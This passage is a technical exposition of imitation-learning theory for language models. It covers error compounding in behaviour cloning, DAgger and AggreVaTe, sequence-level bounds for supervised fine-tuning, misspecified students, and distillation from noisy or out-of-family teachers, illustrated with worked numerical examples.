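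It remains to turn this error rate into lost reward. Imagine that the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert then takes over. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected reward only when the two disagree at that step, and then by at most $\mu$, the most expected reward that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. This quantity is called recoverability. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end takes $H$ such changes, so

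$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mu H \varepsilon.$$

DAgger reaches this bound, plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $\mu H$. With $H = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\mu = 1$, the main term is 1 point out of 1,000. If the expert needs up to 50 steps to repair a mistake, $\mu$ is 50 and the main term rises to 50 points. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, $\mu$ is 1,000 and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that learners cannot always avoid this last case, because the worst-case loss is of order $|S|H^2/N$ even when they can query the expert as they go.

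The comparison between 1,000 and 1 also somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because $\varepsilon$ is the error on the expert's states in the cloning bound but the error on the states that all the learners visited in the DAgger bound. The learners' states can be more varied and harder to fit, especially for a small model. Neural networks also don't satisfy the convexity assumption, and DAgger needs an expert that can advise in any state. In language model training, a larger model can serve as the expert, and on-policy distillation follows the same pattern with a teacher's probabilities in place of the expert's action.

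### Two games and a handwriting test

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. A linear controller steered using a small image of the screen. The track floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. Plain supervised learning did not improve with more of the human expert's laps, since the laps were very similar and included no examples of recovering from a mistake. With SMILe, an earlier method from Ross and Bagnell that mixes policies much as SEARN does, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15.

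In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of each move. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Mario travelled 2,980 units on average with the simplest version of DAgger, and 3,030 with a version in which the expert took some of the actions in early rounds. Supervised learning again stagnated, often with Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed what to do right next to one.

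The last test was sequence labelling, on about 6,600 handwritten words with more than 52,000 letters. A classifier that read each letter by itself got 82% of them right. Adding the previous letter as an input, with teacher forcing during training, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger reached 85.5%, or about 12% fewer errors than teacher forcing, which is a useful gain but much smaller than in the racing game. One version of SEARN did about equally well. Ross and colleagues note that earlier predictions affect only a small part of the input here. The model always gets the correct image of the next letter, even if it misread the last one, so an early error has little chance to spread. A language model writing an essay has less reliable input, because everything after the prompt is its own text.

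### AggreVaTe: what each action costs

DAgger still treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car near a cliff. Once the car goes over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate. A learner that drives off the cliff immediately may therefore agree with the expert very often.

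In the AggreVaTe algorithm, the learner acts until a randomly chosen step, tries some action there, and hands over to the expert for the rest of the run. The total cost from that step on is the training signal. As in DAgger, the data from all rounds are pooled, but the learner trains to choose low-cost actions instead of matching the expert's. As the number of rounds grows, the bound on its regret approaches $H$ times the average extra cost of the best available policy on the pooled data. The factor $\mu$ disappears because that average already reflects how serious each mistake is.

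For the vaccine answer, a developer could let the model write 299 tokens, insert either "plus" or a comma, have the teacher finish the text, and run the comma checker. If the inserted token is a comma, the score is 0 whatever the teacher writes. If it is "plus", the score is usually 1. This adds outcome information to imitation learning, because a score for the whole response determines what the model learns about one token.

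The score depends partly on the expert's skill, though, which can mislead a weaker learner. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road between cliffs and a longer, safe one. If the expert can drive the short road and the learner can't, AggreVaTe trains the learner to take it, because the expert would arrive sooner that way. A small language model might likewise learn to begin proofs that only the expert can finish. SEARN avoids this in principle by letting the current policy complete the sequence, but its users often scored the expert's completion instead to save computation. Ross and Bagnell also propose a variant in which the expert supplies the starting states and the learner finishes the sequence. This variant is a form of reinforcement learning and may work better when the learner cannot match the expert.

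AggreVaTe also needs more runs than DAgger because it gets only one cost from each run, while DAgger gets a label for every step, or 1,000 labels for a 1,000-token answer. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with plain imitation first and then using AggreVaTe to refine the result.

### What recoverability means for text

The value of $\mu$ depends on what the reward measures, because a later sentence can sometimes make up for a mistaken token even though the token cannot be deleted. Suppose the comma rule gives a single point to an answer with no commas. One comma then loses the point for good, so $\mu$ is 1. For 1,000 tokens and an error rate of 0.001, the DAgger bound is again 1, but that is now the entire reward. Behaviour cloning has the same bound here, since a first mistake at any step loses at most one point. A model that writes a comma with probability 0.001 at each token has only a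 37% chance of writing 1,000 tokens without one. To succeed 95% of the time, it needs a probability of about 0.00005. Expert advice on how to continue after a comma cannot recover the point, so training can help only by making the first comma less likely.

Another option is to let the model delete tokens. Cundy and Ermon (2023) argue that after a bad token there may be no natural continuation that leads back to ordinary text, so *SequenceMatch* adds a backspace action that removes the last token. An expert could then undo a comma in one step. The backspace action and a new training objective together gave better results than maximum likelihood in text generation and arithmetic.

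Factual errors are easier to repair. If the vaccine answer wrongly states that all vaccines contain a live virus, an expert who takes over can correct this in the next sentence, and the reader loses little. When only the final answer counts, the model can recover without mentioning the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes tests in which models had to continue from a corrupted reasoning step. Some continuations corrected the error, some carried it through to a wrong answer, and some silently bypassed it and still reached the right one. A silent bypass receives full credit for the answer but leaves a false statement in the text, which matters if people rely on the reasoning.

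But $\mu$ describes what happens if the expert takes over, and a deployed model has to continue by itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives an example in which a model ends its turn without correcting the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 in its own answer, but points out the mistake when the same statement is in the user's message. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) showed that models can recover from errors within one answer, using solutions in which another model had inserted errors such as 15 for 1.5.

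Teaching models to correct themselves by training them on artificial errors seems difficult. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial mistakes into reasoning chains and trained models to notice and correct them. Performance did not improve significantly even on simple tasks, and models that caught a mistake of their own often repeated it. Wu and colleagues attribute much of this to the difference between artificial errors and the models' own. That fits the reasoning behind DAgger, which collects the expert's advice in states that the learner reaches.

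Whether a model can recover from an error also depends on what counts as a step. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega et al., 2025), each step is a turn in which the model submits a complete program and sees some test results. The model can recover from a wrong program because the next one replaces it and the correct solution depends only on the original problem. Jain and colleagues therefore obtain a bound that grows linearly with the number of turns. In their experiments, with small Llama models and greedy decoding, their imitation method beat fine-tuning on successful multi-turn attempts in three of four comparisons. But the runs had at most three turns, too few to distinguish linear from quadratic growth.

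The argument fails when a turn changes something outside the conversation. A model acting as an agent can replace a faulty program, but it cannot recall an email or restore a deleted file that had no backup. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) notes that $\mu$ is very large in many situations where safety matters, and for such actions the DAgger bound may be no better than the bound for cloning.

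## Why likelihood training can avoid that growth

The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning gives the worst case for a given per-step error rate $\varepsilon$, but it does not determine how large $\varepsilon$ will be after training on a given number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues derived the regret directly from the number of demonstrations, for the logarithmic loss that SFT uses, and found that under certain conditions it does not depend on sequence length. Their analysis relies on the fact that the SFT loss is the log-probability of complete sequences, so a 1,000-token demonstration can count as one observation of a whole response instead of 1,000 observations of single tokens.

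### A distance between whole responses

The analysis needs a measure of how far the learner's distribution over complete sequences is from the expert's. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_{\tau}\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ runs over all possible sequences, each including its prompt. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they never produce the same sequence. If the expert always gives one particular answer and the learner gives it 96% of the time, the distance is about 0.04. Some papers put a factor of ½ in front, including Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*.

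Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the learner can choose from, $|\Pi|$ their number, and $n$ the number of demonstrations. If the expert's policy $\pi^*$ is in $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the policy $\hat\pi$ with the lowest SFT loss satisfies

$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The proof compares how probable a candidate policy and the expert each make a random demonstration. If the candidate is at squared distance $D^2$ from the expert, the square root of the ratio of its probability to the expert's averages $1-D^2/2$. Over $n$ independent demonstrations, the product of these square roots averages $(1-D^2/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the candidate fits the data at least as well as the expert is also at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. For a candidate further away than the bound allows, that chance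 is below $\delta/|\Pi|$, so the chance that any such candidate fits as well as the expert is below $\delta$. SFT picks the policy that fits best, and the expert is one of the options, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ it picks a policy within the bound.

This argument does not depend on the number of tokens in each demonstration. The same proof would work for single coin flips or whole books, as long as the demonstrations are independent of each other.

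### From distance to regret

Suppose the expert is deterministic, so it has exactly one response to each prompt, and the total reward for a response lies between 0 and $R$. Let $p$ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's response at least once. As in the derivation of the quadratic bound, the learner loses nothing before its first departure and at most $R$ afterward. The regret is therefore at most $Rp$.

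This $p$ describes the learner writing by itself, whereas the demonstrations contain only the expert's prefixes. We could instead let the expert write and record what the learner would have written at each step. The two procedures are identical up to the first disagreement, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same in both. Exposure bias therefore affects only what happens after the first mistake.

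It remains to connect $p$ to the Hellinger distance. If the learner departs from the expert's answer with probability $p$, that much of its probability lies on sequences that the expert never produces. Each of these adds its full probability to the sum in the definition, so $D_H^2 \ge p$. The regret is then at most $R \cdot D_H^2$. Foster and colleagues state the result with more generous constants:

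$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a pass-or-fail score, $R = 1$. If the logarithm is 20, which corresponds to about 2.4 million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.01$, then 10,000 demonstrations give a bound of 8 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.016. If the expert always followed the comma rule, the learner would follow it at least 98.4% of the time, whether answers were 100 or 100,000 tokens long.

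A longer answer has more opportunities for error but is no harder to learn, because a longer demonstration also exposes more errors. A policy that departs from the expert once in 10,000 tokens would contradict only about 1% of 100-token demonstrations but nearly all 100,000-token ones, so training on the longer ones rules it out almost at once. Someone still has to write all 100,000 tokens of each demonstration, though, and $n$ doesn't reflect that work because it counts complete demonstrations.

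### What the conditions require

The argument about longer demonstrations works only if the model applies what it learned at one position to the others. A transformer does this because it uses the same parameters at every position. If each position had its own policy, chosen from a set $\Pi_0$, there would be $|\Pi_0|^H$ combinations, and the logarithm of the number of possible policies would be about $H$ times as large. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) notes that without a shared rule, the number of demonstrations must in general grow linearly with the length.

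The reward scale matters as well. With one score for the whole response, $R$ stays at 1. With a point for each good token, $R = H$. Writing $L$ for the logarithm of a single shared policy class, or of the class at one position if nothing is shared, the bounds for a deterministic expert are:

| | One score at the end ($R=1$) | A point at every step ($R=H$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same policy at every position | $8L/n$ | $8HL/n$ |
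| Separate policy at each position | $8HL/n$ | $8H^2L/n$ |

Growth is still quadratic in the last cell, which agrees with the lower bound of about $|S|H^2/N$ from Rajaraman and colleagues. Their bound comes from hard tasks in which the expert can follow a different rule at every step. In the cell above, growth is linear, as it is for DAgger when mistakes are easy to repair. With 1,000 tokens and the numbers used before, the linear bound is 16 points out of 1,000, the same 1.6% as for the pass-or-fail score.

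Counting policies is a crude way to measure a neural network's capacity. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 11 billion, and the bound would be useless with fewer than about 90 billion demonstrations. For infinite classes, Foster and colleagues replace the count with a covering number, roughly the number of policies distinguishable at a given precision. That number may be far smaller for a pretrained model during fine-tuning, but it is hard to compute. The theorem is more useful for understanding how regret scales with length than for predicting a particular model's error.

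More recent papers study whether length independence holds under other measures of complexity. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies the strictest form of the problem, in which one wrong action makes the whole chain wrong. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, credit Li with proving that, for a deterministic expert in the model class, learning a long chain takes no more demonstrations in the worst case than learning a single token. However, Li's method is far too slow to use.

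Altabaa and colleagues get nearly the same guarantee by training several models on random resamples of the data and combining their predictions for each token by vote. The vote helps because different models tend to fail at different steps. For a single model that reproduces all its training chains, the required number of demonstrations can still grow with the logarithm of the length. This does not contradict the bound above, because Altabaa and colleagues measure complexity by the VC dimension, which can be small even when $|\Pi|$ is infinite. Logarithmic growth is also mild, since going from 1,000 tokens to a million only doubles the logarithm.

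The theorem also needs discrete actions, which text provides because it comes in tokens. A robot's joint, however, can turn by any angle, and a learner that spreads its probability smoothly over angles will match the expert's exact choice with probability zero. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) points out that the bound for a deterministic expert then becomes trivial, and that rounding actions to a finite set makes learning possible again.

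For language models, the most doubtful condition is that the class contains the expert. A small student may be unable to represent its teacher, and even a large one may be learning from flawed text. Sriraman and colleagues prove that if random errors contaminate the demonstrations, the number needed to match the error-free expert offline can grow exponentially with $H$.

### Experts that vary their answers

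People rarely answer a question twice in the same words, and a teacher model usually samples its tokens. With such a stochastic expert, departing from one particular demonstration is no longer a mistake, and the learner has to match a distribution. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, note that the worst-case regret, over all rewards with a maximum of 1, equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of sequences. That distance can be as large as the square root of $D_H^2$, so the general bound is

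$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \le R\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

If the logarithm is 20, $R=1$ and there are 10,000 demonstrations, this bound is 0.063 instead of 0.016. The length still does not appear in the bound, but the bound now shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

The difference is larger when every token earns a point. Suppose the expert chooses at random between two ways to begin its answer, one leading to $H$ points and the other to none. The learner cannot see the rewards, so it has to copy how often the expert uses each opening. If the expert uses them about equally often, the typical error in the frequency estimated from $n$ demonstrations is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, and an error of 0.001 changes the expected reward by $H/1{,}000$ points. Keeping the typical difference to one point therefore takes about 250,000 demonstrations for 1,000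 tokens and a million for 2,000 tokens. Foster and colleagues show that such quadratic growth in the number of demonstrations is unavoidable in the worst case. If the goal is instead to stay within a fixed percentage of the maximum reward, the required number does not depend on $H$ in this example.

Random wording does not always slow learning. Foster and colleagues also give a sharper bound in which the square-root term depends on how much the expert's random choices affect its expected reward. If the expert varies only between "and" and "plus", the comma checker gives the same score either way, so the square-root term disappears.

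Sorting all answers into those with a comma and those without shows this directly, since grouping outcomes never increases the Hellinger distance. In the example with 10,000 demonstrations, $D_H^2$ is at most 0.004, so if the expert never writes a comma, the learner's chance of writing one is at most 0.4%, even though the expert phrases every answer differently. If 5% of the expert's answers contain a comma, the learner's rate could be as high as about 8.1%. A model trained this way can learn a rule more precisely when its demonstrator never breaks it than when its demonstrator occasionally does.

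### What an interactive expert can add

Plain cloning can match DAgger's linear growth. Foster and colleagues prove that consulting the expert during training cannot, in general, do better than this, even for tasks in which mistakes are easy to repair.

In one example task, one prompt in 10,000 calls for a special style, for which the expert always uses the same one of two conventions, A or B. Each token in the right convention earns a point. The learner can switch conventions at any time, so a wrong token loses only that one point and $\mu = 1$. There is a 37% chance that no such prompt appears in 10,000 runs. The learner then cannot know which convention to use, and a wrong guess loses all $H$ points when such a prompt comes up. DAgger has the same problem as cloning because it queries the expert only about states that the learner reaches. Both methods have an expected loss of order $H/n$.

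The opening-choice example also applies to interactive learners, because each run reveals only one of the expert's random choices of opening, no matter who writes the rest of the answer.

These are worst cases, and interaction can still help on particular problems. Foster and colleagues give some examples, including one in which the expert provides information about the value of actions. The comparison also depends on how annotation is counted. Foster and colleagues count a complete demonstration the same as a run in which the expert comments on every step, while *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts each annotated state separately. The 2024 paper proves that a version of DAgger that asks for one label per round can beat cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. For a 1,000-token answer, that would mean asking a person about one doubtful token rather than having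 them write the whole text. In simulated robot control, interactive methods also did better than cloning when the difference in price between interactive labels and demonstration labels was modest.

### Loss can grow with length even when regret does not

The training loss is a poor guide to these results because the excess log-loss of a sequence has no upper limit and adds up over tokens. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's distribution and the learner's. Xu and colleagues show that the part due to limited data can grow linearly with $H$, and argue that sharing parameters across positions does not prevent this. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* a lower bound of $H/4n$ that holds with probability at least 1/4 for a model with a single shared parameter, even when the class contains the true distribution.

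Rare prompts can make the KL divergence grow with answer length while the regret stays flat. If one prompt in 10,000 concerns a subject missing from the demonstrations, the model may be wrong at every token of its answer. The KL divergence sums these errors, so it is larger for longer answers. Regardless of length, such prompts can raise the squared Hellinger distance by at most 2/10,000 and lower a pass-or-fail score by at most 1/10,000.

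Similarly, when Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task with sequences of different lengths, the final KL divergence grew linearly with length, but coverage did not get worse. Coverage here measures how often a response from the data is at least $N$ times less probable under the model than under the true distribution. If this happens rarely, drawing about $N$ answers and keeping the best is likely to work. So a higher total loss on longer responses does not by itself show that the model performs worse on them.

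The guarantees for maximum likelihood, however, concern the policy that fits the data best, and training may not find it. Chen and colleagues analysed a single pass over the data with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model a few examples at a time. For a simplified class of language models, they found that its coverage guarantee gets worse with length. Normalizing the gradients removed this dependence. A fine-tuned model may thus do worse on long responses because of the optimizer, even if the loss and the data are suitable.

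### Robots, games and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the theory in four environments, varying the horizon and the number of expert demonstrations. Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot, Beamrider is an Atari shooting game, and Car is a driving task. In the fourth, a transformer generates text in a Dyck language, which consists of correctly matched brackets. The theory predicts that, on a fixed reward scale, regret falls with more demonstrations but does not rise with the horizon, provided a longer horizon doesn't make the policy harder to learn.

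Regret on Walker2d and Beamrider was largely independent of the horizon. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that cloning errors must compound quadratically, though Walker2d doesn't directly test the theorem for deterministic experts because its actions are continuous.

In the Dyck task, which is the closest of the four to language modelling, regret grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the policy itself. A model has to track which brackets are still open to close them correctly, and longer sequences can require it to track more. They used the size of the trained networks' weights as a rough measure of complexity, and this also increased with length. The bound does not contain $H$ explicitly, but $\log|\Pi|$ can rise with $H$.

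That explanation is plausible, and it limits what the theorem can predict about long texts. A model can avoid commas by following the same rule at token 10 and token 10,000, but to keep a novel's characters and events consistent, it must use more and more of the earlier text, which may become harder to learn as the novel gets longer. The theorem distinguishes this growing difficulty from compounding errors, but users would see worse long texts in either case.

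### What remains of the older bounds

The bound $H^2\varepsilon$ is still correct when we know only the learner's average error per step. If that error is 0.001 on 1,000-token answers, the mistakes could all fall in one answer out of a thousand, or every answer could contain one. The chance of departing from a deterministic expert at least once is 0.1% in the first case and 100% in the second. With one point per token, regret is at most 1 point in the first case and 1,000 points in the second.

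Foster and colleagues show that cloning need not require far more data than DAgger as sequences get longer. Their proof bounds the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a sequence, and likelihood training reduces that chance directly when the expert is in the model class. A developer who wants to know whether a model avoids the growth in error should measure how many complete responses contain an error, because a per-token accuracy of 99.9% is possible either way.

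## When the teacher is out of reach or makes mistakes

The guarantee that SFT's regret need not grow with sequence length assumes that the student can represent the teacher and that the teacher is worth copying exactly, including its mistakes. Both assumptions often fail for language models.

Rohatgi and colleagues study students that cannot represent their teacher, a condition called misspecification. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) also studies misspecification. Sriraman and colleagues study a student that could represent the teacher but has access only to a noisy version of it. The three papers seem to reach conflicting conclusions about whether teacher feedback on the student's own text helps.

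### How the log loss can pick the worse model

Suppose the teacher has one correct 1,000-token answer to every prompt, no available model matches the teacher, and training must select one of two candidates. Model A is perfect except on one prompt in 10,000, where it gives each correct token a probability of only ½ and is almost certain to answer wrongly, so its overall error rate is 0.01%. Model B answers those prompts correctly, but on 7% of all prompts it gives the correct first token a probability of 0.8 instead of 1, so its overall error rate is 1.4%.

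SFT selects B. A's log loss on each of its bad prompts is 1,000 × log 2, or about 693, which averages 0.069 over all prompts. B's log loss on each of its bad prompts is only −log 0.8, or about 0.22, which averages 0.016. More data would confirm the choice. A's log loss keeps growing with every token after the answer is already lost, but the user loses only one answer, whatever its length. SFT would still select B if B's bad prompts made up as much as 31% of all prompts. With 100-token answers, the limit would be 3.1%.

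This is a version of an example that Rohatgi and colleagues use to prove a more general result. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the teacher and the best model in the class, on the scale from 0 to 2. Even with unlimited data, SFT can return a model at a squared distance of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, until it reaches the maximum. They express guarantees through an approximation factor $C$:

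$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}) \;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^*}) + (\text{a term that vanishes with more data}).$$

If the class contains the teacher, the minimum is 0, so $C$ does not matter. Model A has a squared distance of about 0.0002, so a guarantee with $C = 1{,}000$ would only give a bound of 0.2. For a deterministic teacher, that bound allows up to one wrong answer in five.

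For ordinary SFT, $C$ is of order $H\log W/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails and $W$ is the largest ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to a candidate model's. If a model gives zero probability to a token that the teacher sometimes writes, $W$ is infinite, and a single such token in the data rules out the model, no matter how good it is elsewhere.

Rohatgi and colleagues show how to remove each of the two extra terms. Training on several separate parts of the data and choosing among the resulting models removes $1/\delta$. Mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's inside the logarithm removes $W$, but requires access to the teacher's probabilities. The factor $H$ remains, apart from logarithmic terms.

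SFT's choice of B makes sense under the $\chi^2$ divergence, which heavily penalizes a model for giving tiny probabilities to things the teacher does. By this measure, A is much further from the teacher than B. When some model in the class is close to the teacher in this stricter sense, SFT avoids the growth with $H$.

### Counting each answer once

Changing the token loss cannot remove the factor $H$ in general. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a learner that knows the teacher's probabilities exactly, so its error does not come from limited data. The learner must settle its predictor for each position in order, without looking at what the teacher does later. Minimizing any sum of token losses works this way if each position has its own parameters. They prove that for every such learner, there is a teacher on which it does worse than the best model by a factor of order $H$.

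The proof uses teachers at a squared distance of $2^{-H}$ from the best model. At 1,000 tokens that is about $10^{-301}$, and even a thousand times that would be too small to detect. The theorem rules out a better general guarantee for token losses, but the choice between A and B is stronger evidence of a practical problem. The theorem also does not account for language models sharing parameters across positions.

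A method from statistics, the $\rho$-estimator, brings $C$ down to a constant. It compares two models $\pi$ and $\pi'$ by the ratio $x$ of the probabilities they give to a complete demonstration, and scores the comparison with

$$\tau(x) = \frac{\sqrt{1/x}-1}{\sqrt{1/x}+1},$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. Low scores favour $\pi$. The method adds up the scores over all demonstrations and picks the model whose worst comparison with any rival is least bad. For A against B, each of A's bad prompts contributes almost exactly 1, or 0.0001 on average. B's bad prompts contribute −0.056 each, or −0.0039 on average. The total is negative, so the method picks A. A ruined answer counts once, whether it has ten tokens or a thousand.

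This comparison changes only the unit of scoring. The demonstrations are the same, all written by the teacher, and there is no reward. The result is therefore unusually clean evidence for sequence-level objectives, but it applies only when the student cannot match the teacher.

The $\rho$-estimator is hard to compute because it has to search over pairs of models and its score no longer splits into token terms. Comparing a handful of finished models takes little computation, and Rohatgi and colleagues use the estimator this way to choose among their separately trained models, but training a network with it is harder.

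They also show that a better algorithm is unlikely to solve the problem completely. Their proof covers autoregressive linear models, which compute fixed features of the text so far and learn only how to weight them. It assumes that learning parities with noise is hard, meaning that no fast method can work out which bits of a string determine whether a sum is odd or even from examples that include random errors. Cryptographers commonly make the same assumption. If it holds, no efficient algorithm for these models can make $C$ grow more slowly than every power of $H$, though a factor such as $\sqrt H$ remains possible.

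With a vocabulary of two tokens, more computation can reduce the factor $C$. The algorithm splits the response into blocks of $K$ tokens and applies a relaxed version of the $\rho$-estimator to each block, which reduces $C$ to order $H/K$. At $H = 1{,}000$, blocks of ten tokens would lower $C$ from about 1,000 to about 100. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed $K$. But even if every hidden constant were 1, the proof would require more than $10^{60}$ demonstrations in this example, so the result shows that the tradeoff exists but not that it is usable in practice.

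### Copying a teacher of the same family

Zhang and colleagues tested a case where the student can certainly represent the teacher. They trained a base model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. Since the two have the same architecture, some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher.

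The experiments used small models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, on three tasks. In Countdown, a model has to combine given integers into an expression that equals a target, such as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1) = 24. GSM8K contains school word problems, and DeepScaleR contains about 40,000 harder mathematics problems. On all three, SFT on the teacher's answers matched the teacher's accuracy, and on-policy distillation did not improve accuracy or speed up training.

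SFT did much worse with teachers from outside the family. For Countdown, the reference solutions served as the teacher. For GSM8K, the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems, and the trained student solved far fewer.

The student also forgot more. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by more than 2 points during GSM8K training, compared with at most 0.5 points with SFT or on-policy distillation from the related teacher. On Countdown problems with larger numbers than those in training, SFT from the related teacher matched the teacher's performance, while SFT on the reference solutions did much worse. Other researchers have reported that SFT forgets more and generalizes worse than reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training data rather than to SFT itself, and the comparison supports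 them, since the SFT procedure was the same in both cases.

It is less clear that misspecification is the reason. A student can represent a teacher made by reinforcement learning from the student's own base model, but that teacher's outputs also resemble what the student already writes. DeepSeek's solutions may differ more from the student's usual text, so the student might need far more training to learn them even if it can represent them. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also doesn't include on-policy distillation from the outside teachers, so it shows that SFT fails with them but not that interaction would have helped. Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier studies of distilling large models into small ones for the claim that interaction helps.

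### A limit that has nothing to do with length

Their theory treats a complete response as a single action, so $H = 1$ and errors cannot compound. Fixed demonstrations can still fail. For example, a teacher might usually solve a problem with a short argument that the student cannot produce. The student could learn a longer solution, but the teacher writes it only once in 1,000 attempts. Nearly all the demonstrations are then correct, but almost none help the student choose among the answers it can give.

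Zhang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the probability that the best student gives to a response and the probability that the teacher gives to it. Call it $C_{\text{cov}}$, which is about 1,000 in the example. They prove that for any method that learns only from $N$ teacher demonstrations, there are tasks on which the expected loss of reward is at least of order

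$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{N}\right\},$$

even though both the teacher and the best student earn full reward. With $\log|\Pi| = 20$, getting within 0.05 of full reward would take about 400,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. If the student can represent such a teacher, it can simply copy it, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 1.

Interaction can remove this limit, because the student can generate a long solution and obtain the probability the teacher assigns to it. The algorithm in the proof samples from the student's base model, collects the teacher's scores, and uses them to choose a policy, all without updating the model that generates the text. The result then depends on how well the base model covers the best student's answers. A developer would normally expect better coverage from the student's own base model than from an unrelated teacher.

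The teacher's scores have to be useful for this to work. Zhang and colleagues split the teacher's score for a response, such as its log-probability, into three parts:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \alpha\, r(x,y) + h(x,y) + b(x).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\alpha$ is the weight that the score places on it, $h$ collects the teacher's other preferences, and $b$ depends only on the prompt. Any score can be written this way, so the substantive assumption is about $h$. Suppose that, for every student whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the average of $h$ is at most $\delta$ higher than it is for the most rewarding student. Then each of these students has an average reward within $(\varepsilon+\delta)/\alpha$ of the highest.

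So interaction helps if the teacher's score mostly tracks the reward, or if the other things that affect it differ little among the good students. For instance, a teacher that gives concise proofs higher scores does little harm if every student that gets the right answers has to write long ones.

A toy example shows how the shape of the student class matters. The teacher produces points scattered around (−2, 2), and a point earns a reward if its second coordinate is not negative. In one class of students, the first coordinate of the centre is fixed at 0. The student nearest to the teacher is centred on (0, 2) and earns a reward 97.7% of the time. In another class, the two coordinates of the centre must be equal. The nearest student is centred on (0, 0) and earns a reward only half the time, because raising its second coordinate towards the teacher's would also move its first coordinate further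 from the teacher's.

Zhang and colleagues distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student, using text the student generated. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised the student's average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions from 25.0% to 32.8%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised it only to 27.1%. The estimated bound on lost reward was also lower for Skywork, which fits the theory, but the test covered only two teachers. The estimate also used correct answers and 162 checkpoints from finished training runs, so a developer could not calculate it beforehand to choose a teacher.

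### A teacher that slips

Sriraman and colleagues keep the assumption that the student can represent the intended teacher $\pi^*$. The demonstrations come from a noisy version, which at every step follows

$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu,$$

so that with probability $\eta$ it draws a token from a noise distribution $\nu$ instead. The student has to match the reward of the error-free $\pi^*$. In the simplest version of the problem it knows both $\eta$ and $\nu$, and can fit the data by adding the same noise to each candidate policy.

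That fit does not suffer from length, since maximum likelihood brings the noisy student close to the noisy teacher as usual. Trouble comes in the step from the noisy pair to the clean pair. Sriraman and colleagues prove that

$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}) \;\le\; \frac{2\,(1+\eta(2\kappa-1))}{(1-\eta)^{H+2}}\; D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi_\eta},P^{\pi^*_\eta}).$$

The number $\kappa$ limits how strongly the noise can favour tokens that the clean policies rarely use, and it is 1 if those policies are deterministic. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $H = 1{,}000$, the power of $1-\eta$ contributes a factor of about 24,000. If 10,000 clean demonstrations would be enough, the bound gives about 480 million noisy ones. With 100-token answers, it gives only about 56,000.

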